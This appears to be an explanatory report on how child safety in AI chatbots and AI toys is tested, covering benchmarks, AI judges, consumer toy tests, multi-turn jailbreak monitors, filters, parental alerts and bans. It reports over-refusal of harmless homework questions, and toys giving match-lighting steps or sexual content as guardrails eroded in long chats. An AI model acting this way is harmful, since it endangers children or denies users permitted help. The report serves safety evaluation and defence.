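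KORA has also used a simulated child to test finished products. For *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, it tested 11 apps in their default modes, holding four conversations with each app for each of 26 risks. Its AI judge failed 47% of the 1,144 conversations. The apps' filters and parental controls looked better on inspection than the apps' behavior in the conversations. KORA acknowledges that its simulated child may not talk as children do and that short conversations miss what develops over weeks.

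### One model marking another

People labelled the replies for Safe-Child-LLM, but most of the other benchmarks use language models to do this, which is much cheaper. Khoo and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Haiku to judge its own replies as well as those of the other models. They argue that this matters little because the judge only had to recognise a refusal, not decide whether a reply was safe. This seems reasonable, and Claude's scores show no obvious favouritism, since other models outperformed it under three of the four system prompts.

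KIDBench and ParentEval require more judgment, and both use one DeepSeek model as the judge while testing another. DeepSeek's models did well on both, which may be because they are good with children rather than because the judge is biased. Qwen beat DeepSeek on KIDBench when the models were given the child's age. Arif and colleagues chose their judge for its consistency, valid outputs and low cost. It gave lower scores on average than the six alternatives, but the team did not check its scores directly against experts' scores.

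CAREBench has the most careful check of its AI judges. The three judges are Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 70% of the weight on Claude. All three were also among the models tested, and a newer Claude model ranked first. But the researchers chose the weights to match human verdicts. When the judges passed one reply and failed another to the same prompt, people preferred the passing one 89.3% of the time.

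The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.55 between the model judges and parents and 0.52 between two sets of parents, so the models agreed with parents about as well as parents agreed with each other. The two sets of parents agreed on 78% of replies. No judge can be very accurate on the rest, because there is no settled answer to match.

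Automatic rules can also score replies wrongly. ChildSafe gives a reply zero if it contains a phrase banned for the child's age, and it treats "meet up" as high-risk for the youngest group. A chatbot that told a seven-year-old never to meet up with a stranger would apparently score zero.

Judging errors distort the results of safe models most. If *p* is the true share of unsafe replies, *s* the share of those that the judge catches and *f* the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags, then:

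measured rate = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Suppose the judge catches 90% of unsafe replies and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. A model that gives unsafe replies 2% of the time gets a measured rate of 11.6%, almost six times the true rate. A model that gives them 40% of the time gets 42%, which is nearly right. The second model's true rate is twenty times the first's, but its measured rate is less than four times as high.

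### Why attack success rates from different studies don't compare

Jiao and colleagues treat the share of harmful replies as an attack success rate. On their prompts, GPT-4o gave safe replies about 94.5% of the time, so its attack success rate was about 5.5%. When Hagendorff and colleagues had reasoning models attack GPT-4o, it failed on 61.43% of requests. Both figures could be correct, because they measure different things. The first is the average result of single messages, while the second counts a request as a failure if any of four attackers succeeded at any point in ten turns. The requests, the judges and the standard for failure also differed.

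Rankings can also change between studies. Claude 3.5 Haiku failed to refuse about 71% of MinorBench's questions under the first system prompt, yet it was the most resistant to attack of the 12 models in ParentEval. GPT-5.4 had the worst failure rate in CAREBench, but Herlin places it near the top of KORA's rankings for online safety and for physical and legal safety. CAREBench mostly tests whether a model will help someone harm a child, while KORA tests how a model treats a child user.

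The mix of prompts in a benchmark can by itself make a large difference to a model's failure rate. Suppose a model fails on 2% of ordinary questions and 40% of adversarial ones. Its overall failure rate would be 5.8% on a benchmark with nine ordinary questions for every adversarial one, and 21% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each.

Results also depend on how the model is set to choose its words. Jiao et al. and Arif et al. both set the models to choose the most likely next word each time, which makes results easier to reproduce. Many products choose words partly at random, so a child who asks the same question on five evenings may get a reply that the model would never give under the test settings.

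Comparisons within one benchmark are more reliable than comparisons across benchmarks, as long as the prompts, judge and settings stay the same. A toy maker choosing between two models should therefore run both on the same test, using the toy's own system prompt and filters. It should also count harmful replies and unnecessary refusals separately.

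## Tests of AI toys on sale

Consumer groups and journalists test toys by buying them, setting them up and talking to them. This tests everything a family would get, from the microphone to the last filter, whereas most benchmarks test only the model. But the testers can't ask nearly as many questions this way as they could with an automated test.

At least seven rounds of tests of AI toys on sale appeared between November 2025 and November 2026. PIRG ran three, NBC News two, and Common Sense Media and the BBC one each. The table leaves out NBC's first round, from December 2025. The details of the BBC's tests come from *AI teddy for three-year-olds gave unprompted self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026), and those of NBC's 2026 tests come from Tangermann.

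| Tests | Toys | Length of conversations | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIRG, November 2025 | Four bought, three working | Brief, and from 10 minutes to an hour | Dangerous objects, sex, drugs, violence, religion |
| PIRG, December 2025 | Four | Brief and longer | Dangerous objects, sex |
| Common Sense Media, January 2026 | Three | Not stated | Set questions and free play |
| BBC, November 2026 | At least two | Not stated | How babies are made, running away from home |
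| NBC News, November 2026 | Several | Not stated | Historical atrocities, spelling |
| PIRG, November 2026 | Seven | Some of them long | Dangerous objects, sex |

*AI toy dangers abound and parents should be vigilant, new report warns* (Combs, 2025) gives the figure of four toys for December. The four were probably the three working toys from November and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, a plastic toy sold for children as young as three.

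### Plain questions about dangerous objects

PIRG bought four toys for its first tests, but one of them, Robot MINI, could not stay connected to the internet. The other three were Kumma, a bear made by FoloToy; Miko 3, a wheeled robot; and Grok, a stuffed rocket made by Curio and unrelated to xAI's model of the same name. Murray and colleagues asked these three about guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags. They set the user's age to five on Grok and Miko 3, but Kumma had no age setting.

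Grok declined most of these questions, though it suggested a kitchen drawer for plastic bags. Miko 3 gave likely places for plastic bags and matches, and Kumma did so for knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. The toys had no information about the tester's home, so their answers were guesses based on where families usually keep these things. Many five-year-olds already know where their family keeps plastic bags.

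Instructions are more serious, because a child can follow them. When the testers asked Kumma how to light a match, it said that matches were for grown-ups and then explained the steps. A year later, according to Daily Voice, the GoLabs AI Panda, a $120 stuffed toy, warned about burns, gave a step-by-step guide to lighting a match, and listed ten places to look for knives.

Both toys gave a warning but also the information it was about. That is a reasonable way to answer an adult, who can use both parts, but a five-year-old may remember only the steps.

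Kumma's match instructions came from Mistral Large, which the testers had selected instead of the default model, GPT-4o. A family that never changed this setting might not have heard them. But GPT-4o produced the bear's answers about where to find knives, as well as its sexual content.

Summaries can make the toys sound more alike than they were. The blogger Jacobs quotes PIRG's December follow-up as saying that all the toys it tested told researchers where to find potentially dangerous objects. In November's results, that was true of Grok only because it told them where to find plastic bags. Murray and colleagues also mention a *New York Times* article in which someone used more aggressive prompting to get another Curio toy to say where to find more dangerous things, including guns. They doubted that a young child could do the same.

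### Sexual content in longer conversations

Murray and colleagues asked the toys about sex, drugs and violence both early in a conversation and in sessions of ten minutes to an hour. Early on, all three toys tended to dodge the question or refer the user to an adult, although Kumma often gave some information first. A test of opening questions alone would have shown Kumma to be somewhat worse than the others, but not alarming.

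The toys behaved differently in longer sessions. Grok readily talked about dying gloriously in battle in Norse mythology, but when a tester playing a Norse warrior asked about having weapons, it steered the game back to make-believe. Miko 3 retained almost nothing from one prompt to the next. Its software apparently did not give the model a transcript of the conversation, except in one mode where it could remember a few prompts. This made the robot dull to talk to, but it also made it harder to escalate gradually from earlier prompts.

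Kumma, running on GPT-4o, did far worse. One conversation began with a children's cartoon and innocent ideas for a date before the tester introduced an adult sexual term. Kumma explained the term, asked the tester a personal question, and later brought up sexual subjects the tester had not mentioned. It became more explicit in other conversations of up to an hour. In at least one of those, the tester raised several sexual topics and kept asking about them.

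Murray and colleagues accept that a child is unlikely to use that term or ask those questions in the same way. They were more concerned that Kumma would escalate from a single unsuitable word, which could happen even if the child did not understand it.

FoloToy's chief executive, Larry Wang, told CNN that the company had withdrawn all its AI toys and begun an internal safety audit (*Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice*). Curio, whose toy had done much better, said it had "meticulously designed" its guardrails and was working on PIRG's findings, according to The Republic's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season*.

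By mid-December, Kumma was back on sale. PIRG tested it again and reported that it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed the sexual subjects, according to Harding's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. The same follow-up found that another toy, the Alilo bunny, discussed sexual topics in detail, according to Landymore's *Another AI-Powered Children’s Toy Just Got Caught Having Wildly Inappropriate Conversations*. Alilo told NBC News that it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed" review.

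In PIRG's 2026 tests, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even in longer chats. The Alilo bunny gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running, and so did the GoLabs panda. These are the two toys mentioned earlier whose filters became less reliable as conversations continued, a possible case of guardrail erosion. PIRG concluded that "whatever fix Alilo put in place has proven insufficient".

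One of three working toys gave sexually explicit answers in PIRG's first report and two of seven did in 2026, but PIRG chose the toys itself and tested a different set each year, so these results don't show whether AI toys in general became safer or more dangerous. Comparing results for individual toys shows that a toy's limits can improve from very poor to effective even in a long conversation, and that a maker's promise to review a product may not lead to such an improvement.

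### Words that the toys misheard

Some of the strangest replies probably came from speech recognition errors. Miko 3 sometimes misheard its own name as the title of a shooting game for players aged 17 and over. It then talked about the game, and once asked a tester whether they enjoyed playing it. This happened to several of PIRG's researchers, including when the user's age was set to five, and to one who had used the feature meant to tune the robot to a person's voice. The replies were more odd than harmful, since Miko 3 never mentioned the game's violence.

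In November 2026, a BBC reporter tested Doubao, a plush toy for children aged three and over, which a website sells in Britain as My Baby Bunny for £75. After asking it how babies are made, she asked it to define the word "sexual". The toy responded as if she had talked about killing, and told her to call the emergency services and move away from anything she could use to hurt herself. It apologised when she pointed out that she hadn't mentioned self-harm.

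If the toy misheard her, one of its guardrails may have responded as intended to words she didn't say. Stronger guardrails would not prevent this kind of failure, and more sensitive ones might cause it more often. A benchmark that sends typed questions to a model would miss it.

The evidence for mishearing is better for Miko 3, which displays what it has heard on its screen, than for Doubao, where mishearing is inferred from the reply. The BBC asked the website that sold the toy, people in the industry and several possible makers, but could not find out who made it, so nobody could check a transcript or explain what had happened.

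The BBC also tested Curio's Grem, which referred sensitive questions, such as how to run away from home, to adults. Curio said that child safety guided its product development.

### Pressed, drifted or unprompted

A reply that a tester worked for an hour to get is less worrying for most families than one a toy gives without being asked. In the table below, "pressed" means the tester asked for the content, whether once in plain words or persistently. "Drifted" means the conversation reached the subject in small, unplanned steps, and "unprompted" means the toy introduced the subject.

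| Failure | Who raised the subject | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Places to find dangerous objects, 2025 and 2026 | Tester, apparently in plain questions | Pressed, lightly |
| Steps for lighting a match (Kumma in 2025, GoLabs panda in 2026) | Tester, apparently in plain questions | Pressed, lightly |
| Kumma's first sexual answers, 2025 | Tester, with one adult term | Pressed, lightly |
| Kumma's most explicit answers, 2025 | Both | Pressed hard, with unprompted additions |
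| Alilo bunny's sexual answers, December 2025 | Apparently the tester | Probably pressed |
| Alilo bunny's and GoLabs panda's sexual answers, 2026 | Not reported | Pressed or drifted |
| Pixie-Paw cat's accounts of atrocities, 2026 | Probably the tester | Probably pressed, lightly |
| Miko 3's talk of a shooting game, 2025 | Toy, after mishearing its name | Unprompted |
| Doubao's crisis message, 2026 | Toy, apparently after mishearing a question | Unprompted |

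Most of the failures came after testers asked for the content, but many needed only one plain question. Testers got a guide to lighting a match without using a persona, a story or a long buildup. Such cases suggest a missing or weak limit more than a jailbreak, and a curious child could run into them on the first day of use.

The Pixie-Paw cat's replies were among the most disturbing in these tests, because its accounts of mass killings included sexual violence. The replies were about the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar and a Soviet massacre of Polish prisoners in the Second World War. Tangermann does not report what NBC's testers asked, but they probably named these events, since a toy cat is unlikely to bring them up during ordinary play. An older child doing history homework might also name them, but a three-year-old would not.

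Kumma is harder to classify because a tester raised the subject and the bear then expanded on it. The bear's additions are the more useful finding for a toy maker. A filter that blocks listed words in the child's speech might have stopped the tester's opening, but stopping the bear from introducing other subjects later would have required an output filter.

None of the failures is clearly a case of drift. According to Jacobs, two toys in PIRG's December follow-up discussed sexual practices when the testers asked about them. Even when PIRG's testers began with a cartoon, they knew which subjects they wanted to reach. News reports often use words similar to "drift", such as "veer" in Belsky's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (2026).

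This gap matters because a small child is more likely to drift towards a subject than to press for it. Testers could look for drift by playing with a toy for an hour without raising any adult subject and recording what comes up. Common Sense Media's free play probably came closest to this, but its main figure combines replies from free play with replies to set questions.

The clearest unprompted behaviour had little to do with forbidden subjects, and a jailbreak test would miss it because no one was trying to get a forbidden reply. When PIRG's testers told Miko 3 that they were leaving, it sometimes discouraged them, once by replying "Oh, no" and saying that it enjoyed being with them. In 2026, a robotic pet called the Ropet Kamomo unexpectedly photographed a researcher, even in a mode that its maker says prevents this.

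### How often a child would hear such replies

Common Sense Media judged 27% of the toys' replies in its tests inappropriate for children. These included replies about self-harm and drugs, risky advice and unsafe role-play. In the group's poll, only 4% of parents whose children used AI toys reported that the toy had said something inappropriate, while 33% were unsure. The group infers from this that the real rate is much higher than parents report.

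The 27% is a share of replies, while the 4% is a share of families. If 27% of replies in ordinary play were inappropriate, and replies were independent, the chance of at least one inappropriate reply in ten would be 1 − 0.73^10, or about 96%. Nearly every family would have encountered one on the first afternoon. Even though parents surely miss a good deal and some were unsure, it would then be surprising that so few had noticed any.

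More likely, the testers asked harder questions than children usually do, and the group applied a stricter standard than many parents would. Some of the replies it counted showed "inappropriate boundaries", which a parent might not notice or mind. PIRG also included the toys' answers about whether God is real, because some parents would prefer to have that conversation themselves, though it acknowledged that others would be happy with the answers.

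The 27% figure is also weak evidence about the youngest children, because Common Sense Media set its test accounts to ages between six and 13. Its strongest advice, to keep AI toys away from children of five and under, rests mainly on concerns about emotional attachment and young children's trouble telling AI from people.

A good result can also be misleading. Because the toys' answers varied from one attempt to the next, Murray and colleagues describe what they published as simply a sample. A toy that fails in a quarter of long conversations would still pass five in a row about 24% of the time, and ten in a row about 6% of the time. Kumma's clean performance in 2026 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many long conversations PIRG held with it.

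Tests by adults posing as children can't show how often real children hear such replies. The best evidence would be a random sample of conversations from homes, reviewed with the families' consent by people outside the company. The toys Grem and Bondu already provide written transcripts, but collecting these private conversations for research would add to the privacy problems that PIRG and Common Sense Media criticise.

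### Results after a software update

A maker can change how a toy behaves without changing anything a buyer would notice. Kumma, a bear, was the worst of the toys in PIRG's first report, in November, but passed when PIRG asked about the same subjects a month later. Parents who read only the first report would have had the wrong idea of the bear on sale at Christmas.

PIRG's tests do not show what caused the improvement. OpenAI had suspended FoloToy a day after the first report, so FoloToy may have switched to another model. It may also have rewritten the system prompt or added a filter. Without knowing the cause, nobody can predict whether the improvement would last through the next change of model. The 2026 result is encouraging because it came almost a year later, but it covers only the version that PIRG tested.

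It is unclear why the Alilo bunny failed twice. In its verdict, PIRG assumes that Alilo installed a fix that was too weak. But a later update may have undone a working fix, or Alilo may never have made one. A tester would hear the same responses in each case, though each would call for a different remedy.

Changes to individual toys may also have little effect on the market as a whole. Tangermann notes that NBC News reached almost the same conclusions in a similar investigation the year before. New toys keep coming out, and the makers of some, like Doubao, are impossible to trace.

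A tester who wanted to check whether a result still holds would have to put the same questions to the same toy several times after each update, and record the date, the software version and, if the maker discloses it, the model. This becomes harder once shops stop selling a toy, even though the toys already sold can still receive updates. According to Belsky, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's withdrew some toys in November 2026 that a watchdog had flagged.

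## Defences and the attacks each can stop

If a toy bear fails a test, its maker can rewrite the bear's instructions, retrain the model, add filters, monitor whole conversations, end them sooner or alert a parent. A shop or a government can also take the bear off sale. The entries in this table are inferences from how each measure works, not test results.

| Defence | Attacks it can stop | Effect on drift | Main cost to the child |
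|---|---|---|---|
| Child-specific instructions | Few, but they improve answers to plain questions | Weakens as the conversation grows | Some harmless subjects become off limits |
| Safety training | Human-crafted and cross-lingual attacks that resemble the training examples | Some, if the examples include long conversations | Refusals of harmless pretend play |
| Input filter | Known prompts and the near-nonsense that search programs find | None, if it checks messages one at a time | Blocked questions |
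| Output filter | Any family, if the reply is recognisably unsafe | Can catch the unsafe reply that the drift leads to | Blocked answers |
| Whole-conversation monitoring | Escalation and decomposition, by a person or an AI model | Can catch boundary walking early | Interrupted games, less privacy |
| Limits on length or topic | Attacks that need many turns | Reduce boundary walking and guardrail erosion | Games that end too soon |
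| Parental alerts | None directly | None directly | Less privacy, and danger if the parent is the threat |
| Removal from sale | All, but only for toys that nobody has bought yet | The same | Loss of whatever the toy did well |

### Instructions that mention the child

An instruction in the system prompt takes almost no effort to add, and good evidence supports it for ordinary questions, since models improved so much in KIDBench and KORA when given the user's age. It helps a curious child more than it hinders someone trying to get around the limits, because the instruction is only text and a persona or story adds more text that works against it.

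Stating the age did not slow the decline in quality over KIDBench's five turns. A maker could try repeating the instruction with every message, so that it is never far back in the transcript. *TRACE* (2026), a study of attacks over several turns, includes a defence that puts a reminder to answer responsibly around each user message. In the experiment by Hagendorff and colleagues, an instruction added to every message nearly stopped their AI attackers, which gives some reason for optimism.

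How much a child loses depends on how the chatbot's instructions are worded. An instruction to refer questions about fire to a grown-up takes little away from a six-year-old, but an instruction to avoid anything frightening would rule out shipwrecks, dragons and most fairy tales.

### KIDLlama and training for child safety

Arif and colleagues used KIDBench to train Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough for a cheap product, to answer children. Six other models wrote answers to children's questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro criticised the answers, and the six models revised them over two rounds. The researchers kept only answers with full marks on every measure, which left 22,097 for training.

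To produce KIDLlama, Llama was first trained to imitate these answers. It then generated its own, which a separate model called KIDGuardLlama scored and criticised, and higher scores served as the reward.

Three people compared KIDLlama's answers to 90 questions with those of Qwen-3.6-27B, a model more than three times its size. Each preferred KIDLlama's answer on 53 to 56 questions and Qwen's on 27 to 37. A child psychologist and a second reviewer with training in psychology also preferred KIDLlama in blind comparisons, but they wanted less excessive validation and clearer advice about what to do.

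KIDLlama did particularly well at naming someone else a child could turn to, such as a teacher or school nurse, if the usual adult was unsafe or unavailable. It did so in all 16 replies that the researchers checked for this, while the original Llama did so in none. The sample is small, but a child needs this kind of answer when a parent is causing the harm.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro influenced KIDLlama's training and also produced the automatic scores, so the human comparisons are better evidence. They show that KIDLlama gives children better answers. Arif and colleagues did not attack the model, so the comparisons don't show whether it resists jailbreaks. Safety training works best on requests that resemble its examples, as early Claude models showed with role-play.

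Training may also carry over poorly between languages. When Arif and colleagues translated KIDBench's questions, models scored significantly lower in Urdu than in English, Mandarin or Hindi. Small models, including the one they used to build KIDLlama, had the most trouble. A maker that sells a toy in several countries therefore needs to test it in each language, even if the training worked well in English.

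### Filters, and what their accuracy means

An output filter checks the reply, so it doesn't matter who or what produced the attack. If a person, a search program and an AI agent each get the bear to explain how to light a candle, the filter has the same explanation to catch each time. It can also catch replies from an altered model, as long as it runs separately from that model.

A filter that checks each reply separately will miss harm that no single reply contains, such as a forbidden answer that the user has split into parts. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (2025) adds that common guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, may struggle to detect harm that is only implied or depends on context. Detection is even harder for input filters, because they check only the pirate story and not the bear's reply.

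KIDGuardLlama can serve as an output filter as well as a trainer. Arif and colleagues trained it to imitate the scores of the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so that a product could check replies more cheaply. On test examples, its score matched DeepSeek's exactly 79.7% of the time and was within one point on the five-point scale 96.1% of the time. These figures measure agreement with another model, not with experts. A toy maker would also want to know what share of unsafe replies the filter catches and what share of harmless ones it blocks.

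Even good figures for both can be misleading. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 messages are unsafe, and that a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest:

- Unsafe messages stopped: 20 × 0.95 = 19
- Unsafe messages missed: 1
- Harmless messages blocked: 980 × 0.02 = 19.6, or about 20

About half of the messages the filter blocks are harmless. If only two messages in 1,000 were unsafe, it would block about two unsafe messages and about 20 harmless ones. The safer a toy is without the filter, the larger the share of blocked messages that are harmless.

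A second filter with the same accuracy would catch some of the unsafe messages that the first one misses. If the two made their mistakes independently, only one unsafe message in 400 would get past both, but together they would block about 39 harmless messages instead of 20. In practice both would probably miss the same indirect wordings, so the benefit would be smaller.

Wrongly blocking a child who is reporting abuse is much worse than wrongly blocking a question about dragons. Egal and Taskin (2026) argue in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* that current systems have no way to treat the child's report differently. They examined 174 categories from 17 safety taxonomies, benchmarks and policies, and found 30 definitions too vague to classify. Among the other 144 categories, 104 concerned the model's output, 25 the user's intent and 15 the user's own situation.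 None covered a child disclosing that another person was hurting them.

Egal and Taskin also wrote five artificial disclosures and sent them to six consumer chatbots. None of the 30 replies included the kind of open follow-up question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. The test was small, and Egal and Taskin scored it themselves. The chatbots did better when the danger was explicit. All six recognised it when the simulated child described a friend's abuse and asked how to keep it secret.

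*CR4T* (2026) rewrites unsuitable replies for adolescents instead of blocking them. It had the most trouble with risky and illegal behaviour, where many prompts contained subtle pressure or persuasion that was hard to redirect in a short exchange. *SaplingGuard* (2026), which adapts its safeguards to a profile of the adolescent, scores a standard safety warning as neutral. That seems a fairer standard for a children's product than counting every refusal as a success, though building a profile means collecting more information about the child.

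### Classifiers that read the whole conversation

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* proposes a monitor that updates three signals after every turn:

- how far the subject has moved from where the conversation began;
- how much sensitive information has built up;
- whether the model has begun to refuse less often.

A system that scores the conversation as a whole can detect gradual escalation even when each message looks acceptable on its own. If the combined score passes a threshold, the system might show a warning or switch to stricter rules.

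The researchers measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a classifier rates a randomly chosen risky conversation above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A simple weighted sum of the three signals reached only about 0.60 on their artificial conversations, so they trained a small model, CRA-Net, to do the scoring.

Two existing guard models, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, scored close to 1 on the artificial conversations when given the full transcript. On attacks written by people, Qwen3Guard scored 0.997, CRA-Net 0.919 and Llama Guard 3 0.695. A toy maker might therefore do well with an existing guard model and no special system, but could not rely on scores from artificial conversations to choose one.

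These scores are probably too high. The 750 risky conversations came from a collection of attacks and the 222 harmless ones from chats that people had shared online, so a classifier could partly succeed by telling the two sources apart. Each conversation contained only three user messages. The researchers found a worse flaw in another collection, where every risky conversation had three user messages and every harmless one had a single message, so counting messages gave a perfect score.

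How early a classifier flags an escalating conversation matters as much as whether it flags it at all. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested two classifiers that need little computing power on 500 artificial conversations that escalated over five turns to an openly malicious request. One classifier flagged all of them, usually by the second turn. The other caught 96%, but only at the last turn, when an ordinary single-message filter would have had the same chance. The first classifier's early detection may be largely due to the test conversations following a template whose wording it could recognise, which children's conversations don't.

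Children constantly change subject when they play, from birthday cakes to dinosaurs to pirates, so a monitor that treats distance from the first topic as a warning sign could interrupt a harmless game. *TRACE* adapts Llama Guard 3 to whole conversations and classifies a harmless-looking message as unsafe if the conversation is heading towards harm. This would catch boundary walking, but it might also flag a child who has moved from cakes to candles, even when the chatbot was about to give a safe answer.

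*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) reports that some training datasets label every attempted jailbreak as a jailbreak, while others label only the successful ones. A monitor trained to flag every attempt would flag a child even when the bear had already handled the question well. To detect guardrail erosion, the monitor also has to read the bear's replies, because the child's messages may all be harmless.

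Monitoring also requires the company to process, and perhaps store, an hour of a six-year-old's conversation. A monitor that checks only one conversation would still miss a forbidden request that a user has split across several.

### Shorter conversations and fewer subjects

A maker can instead clear the transcript after a set number of turns. If the drifting bear from the 60-turn calculation had six fresh conversations of ten turns each, its chance of failing at least once would fall from about 98% to 49%. The steady bear's would stay at 11%, because its chance of failing on each turn doesn't depend on the length of the conversation.

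The case for limiting conversation length is inferred from tests in which long conversations went worse than short ones. A limit would not stop an attack that fits in one message, and it works only if the new conversation keeps nothing from the old one. A toy that carries a summary from one session to the next may also carry over some of what went wrong. The limit can also interrupt a child's game, because a chatbot playing a pirate captain would forget the story when the conversation restarts.

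Topic limits can be stricter. A maths tutor can decline everything except maths, and a toy can go back to approved lines like Hello Barbie's. According to Giella, PIRG's researchers noted that parents can switch off Miko 3's chatbot entirely. This removes the risk of an improvised reply, but also the open-ended conversation that distinguishes the toy from its predecessors.

### Parental alerts in ChatGPT

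Ersoz and colleagues tested what parents learn when a child's account runs into ChatGPT's limits. They used the automated process described earlier to build a set of prompts in a child's voice, covering seven kinds of harm. Adult testers entered these prompts, with small changes, in an account set up for a child with parental controls on, while the researchers watched the linked parent's email inbox. They also tried two older models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o.

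ChatGPT 5 judged whether each reply was appropriate, borderline or inappropriate. People reviewed all the replies that it flagged and a tenth of those that it passed. The study used four measures:

- notification rate, the share of sessions that triggered an alert to the parent;
- leak-through rate, the share of sessions with an inappropriate reply;
- over-blocking rate, the share of harmless educational prompts that met a refusal or a strong block;
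- intervention rate, the share of sessions in which the child saw a warning or a safer version of the answer.

The results for the newest model were:

| Kind of harm | Alerts to the parent | Leak-through | Visible warnings or safer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Sometimes, more than for any other kind | Almost none | Frequent |
| Pornography | Sometimes | Low | Frequent |
| Health advice | Sometimes | Low | Sometimes |
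| Privacy, fraud, hate speech, malware | None | Almost none | Uncommon |

In the four categories without alerts, the model mostly refused or gave a safer answer, so few harmful replies went unreported. But parents were not told that their child had been asking about these subjects, nor were they told about some borderline replies. In one published example about privacy, the child saw no warning and the parent received no alert.

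The older models let through more unsafe content, including mildly sexual material and fragments of dangerous health advice. Over-blocking was also common. ChatGPT refused harmless questions about anatomy for homework, historical texts that quoted slurs, and how to avoid being hacked. Sensitive keywords seemed to cause most of these refusals, even when the educational purpose was clear, and parents were not notified of them either.

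Ersoz and colleagues recommend alerts for more kinds of harm, settings that parents can adjust, and short summaries that include wrongly blocked questions. They also prefer giving a safer answer over refusing outright when a question is plausibly educational.

The study provides better support for its main finding, that alerts were selective, than for any estimate of how often ChatGPT fails. It omits the number of sessions and the exact rates of leak-through and over-blocking. Its introduction describes a comparison with parental controls on and off, but the results cover only an account with them on. The low leak-through may therefore come from the model rather than the controls, which would fit the worse results from older models.

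The judge received only the two turns before each reply, so it could have missed slow drift. It also came from the same company as the product. Alerts may have been missing because of company policy or because emails were delayed or grouped. A later update could have changed any of these results.

An alert to a parent comes too late to stop a reply. In two published examples, the alerts arrived four and 12 minutes after the session. An alert can still help the parent prevent the next conversation from going the same way.

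More alerts would not necessarily be better. A system as accurate as the filter in the worked example would send a false alarm about half the time, and parents might stop reading its emails. Egal and Taskin point out a more serious danger, that the parent who receives the alert may be the person hurting the child.

### Whether to repair toys or withdraw them

On November 23, 2026, more than 150 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys. "These products should be shown to be safe before they reach children," they wrote, according to Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026). They objected to withdrawing toys one at a time after each had caused harm.

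Amazon responded by removing most AI toys and requiring brands to get approval before selling one. This puts AI toys in the same screening tier as life jackets and car tyres. To gain approval, a toy must filter unsuitable content, offer parental controls and let parents see and erase the data it holds about their child (TechSpot, *Amazon cracks down on AI toys after tests expose disturbing chatbot responses*, 2026). The removals cover only the United States and Canada, according to *Breaking News*, a statement from the campaign group Fairplay (Verghese, 2026).

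eBay went further on December 4, with a worldwide ban on "toys designed or advertised for children that connect to a companion AI chatbot", as Faisal (2026), in *eBay Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Children Worldwide*, quotes the policy.

Miko's robots were among the products that Amazon removed. In a statement to Giella, the company said that it builds its robot specifically for children aged five to ten, that the robot beats leading general models in Miko's own child-safety tests, and that PIRG had found its guardrails the most consistent. PIRG's researchers did see an improvement in Miko 3, which protested less when they said goodbye. Miko's own tests are weak evidence, but Amazon evidently removed some of the better toys as well as the worst.

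Kumma's improvement suggests that repair can work, but the Alilo bunny failed PIRG's tests two years running, so waiting for repair is risky. Repair also depends on someone being able to find the maker and hold it to its promises, which the BBC could not do for Doubao.

Withdrawing a toy from sale has practical problems too. Bot Mutiny cites the group Alliance 4 Children as saying that one plush bunny returned to Amazon under another seller 48 hours after its removal. Amazon then removed it again. Withdrawal also doesn't affect the toys children already have.

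Amazon's approach lets a brand fix its toy but requires the brand to seek approval before selling it. The value of this approach will depend on the approval tests, since a toy can have features such as content filtering and parental controls and still fail after an hour of conversation. Rachel Franz of Fairplay wants Amazon to disclose how it will approve toys and to involve experts in child development.

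Some of Franz's objections would remain even if better guardrails let a toy pass every test. She told Giella that children need human relationships and offline play, and that AI toys must not displace them. That objection might be stronger for a toy that children enjoyed more.

The Toy Association, the American industry group, opposes moratoriums and wants further study, according to The Dispute Index's *AI chatbot toy ban* (2026). Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) argues that a ban is too broad and would deny children technology that might benefit them. Children Now (2026), which sponsored the California bill, called existing toy rules outdated and wanted a pause while legislators update them.

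### What California's law prohibits

Governor Gavin Newsom approved Senate Bill 867 on September 10, 2026. The bill bars anyone from making or selling a toy that includes a companion chatbot, offering one to a retailer, or possessing one with intent to sell it (GovBuddy, *SB 867*, 2026). It does not ban families from owning one. It defines a toy as a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16. An earlier version covered toys for children under 18 (CalMatters, *SB 867*, 2026).

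The section expires on January 1, 2031. It gives no start date, but Giella reports that the restrictions take effect on January 1, 2027, making this a four-year moratorium. New York's version lasts five years from February 22, 2027, and covers toys for children aged 12 and under. Its penalties reach $15,000 a day for each violation, according to Giella (2026), in *Five biggest toys banned for children in New York*.

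California's law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. It exempts some voice assistants and video-game characters with narrow limits on what they can discuss. A plush bear that chats freely and remembers a child's dog would almost certainly fall under the ban. A maker might argue that the ban does not cover a bear with no memory and a few fixed subjects, and a court would have to decide.

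The ban on toys does not cover standalone software. A ten-year-old in California could still open a companion app on a tablet and talk to the same model that the law prohibits in a toy bear.
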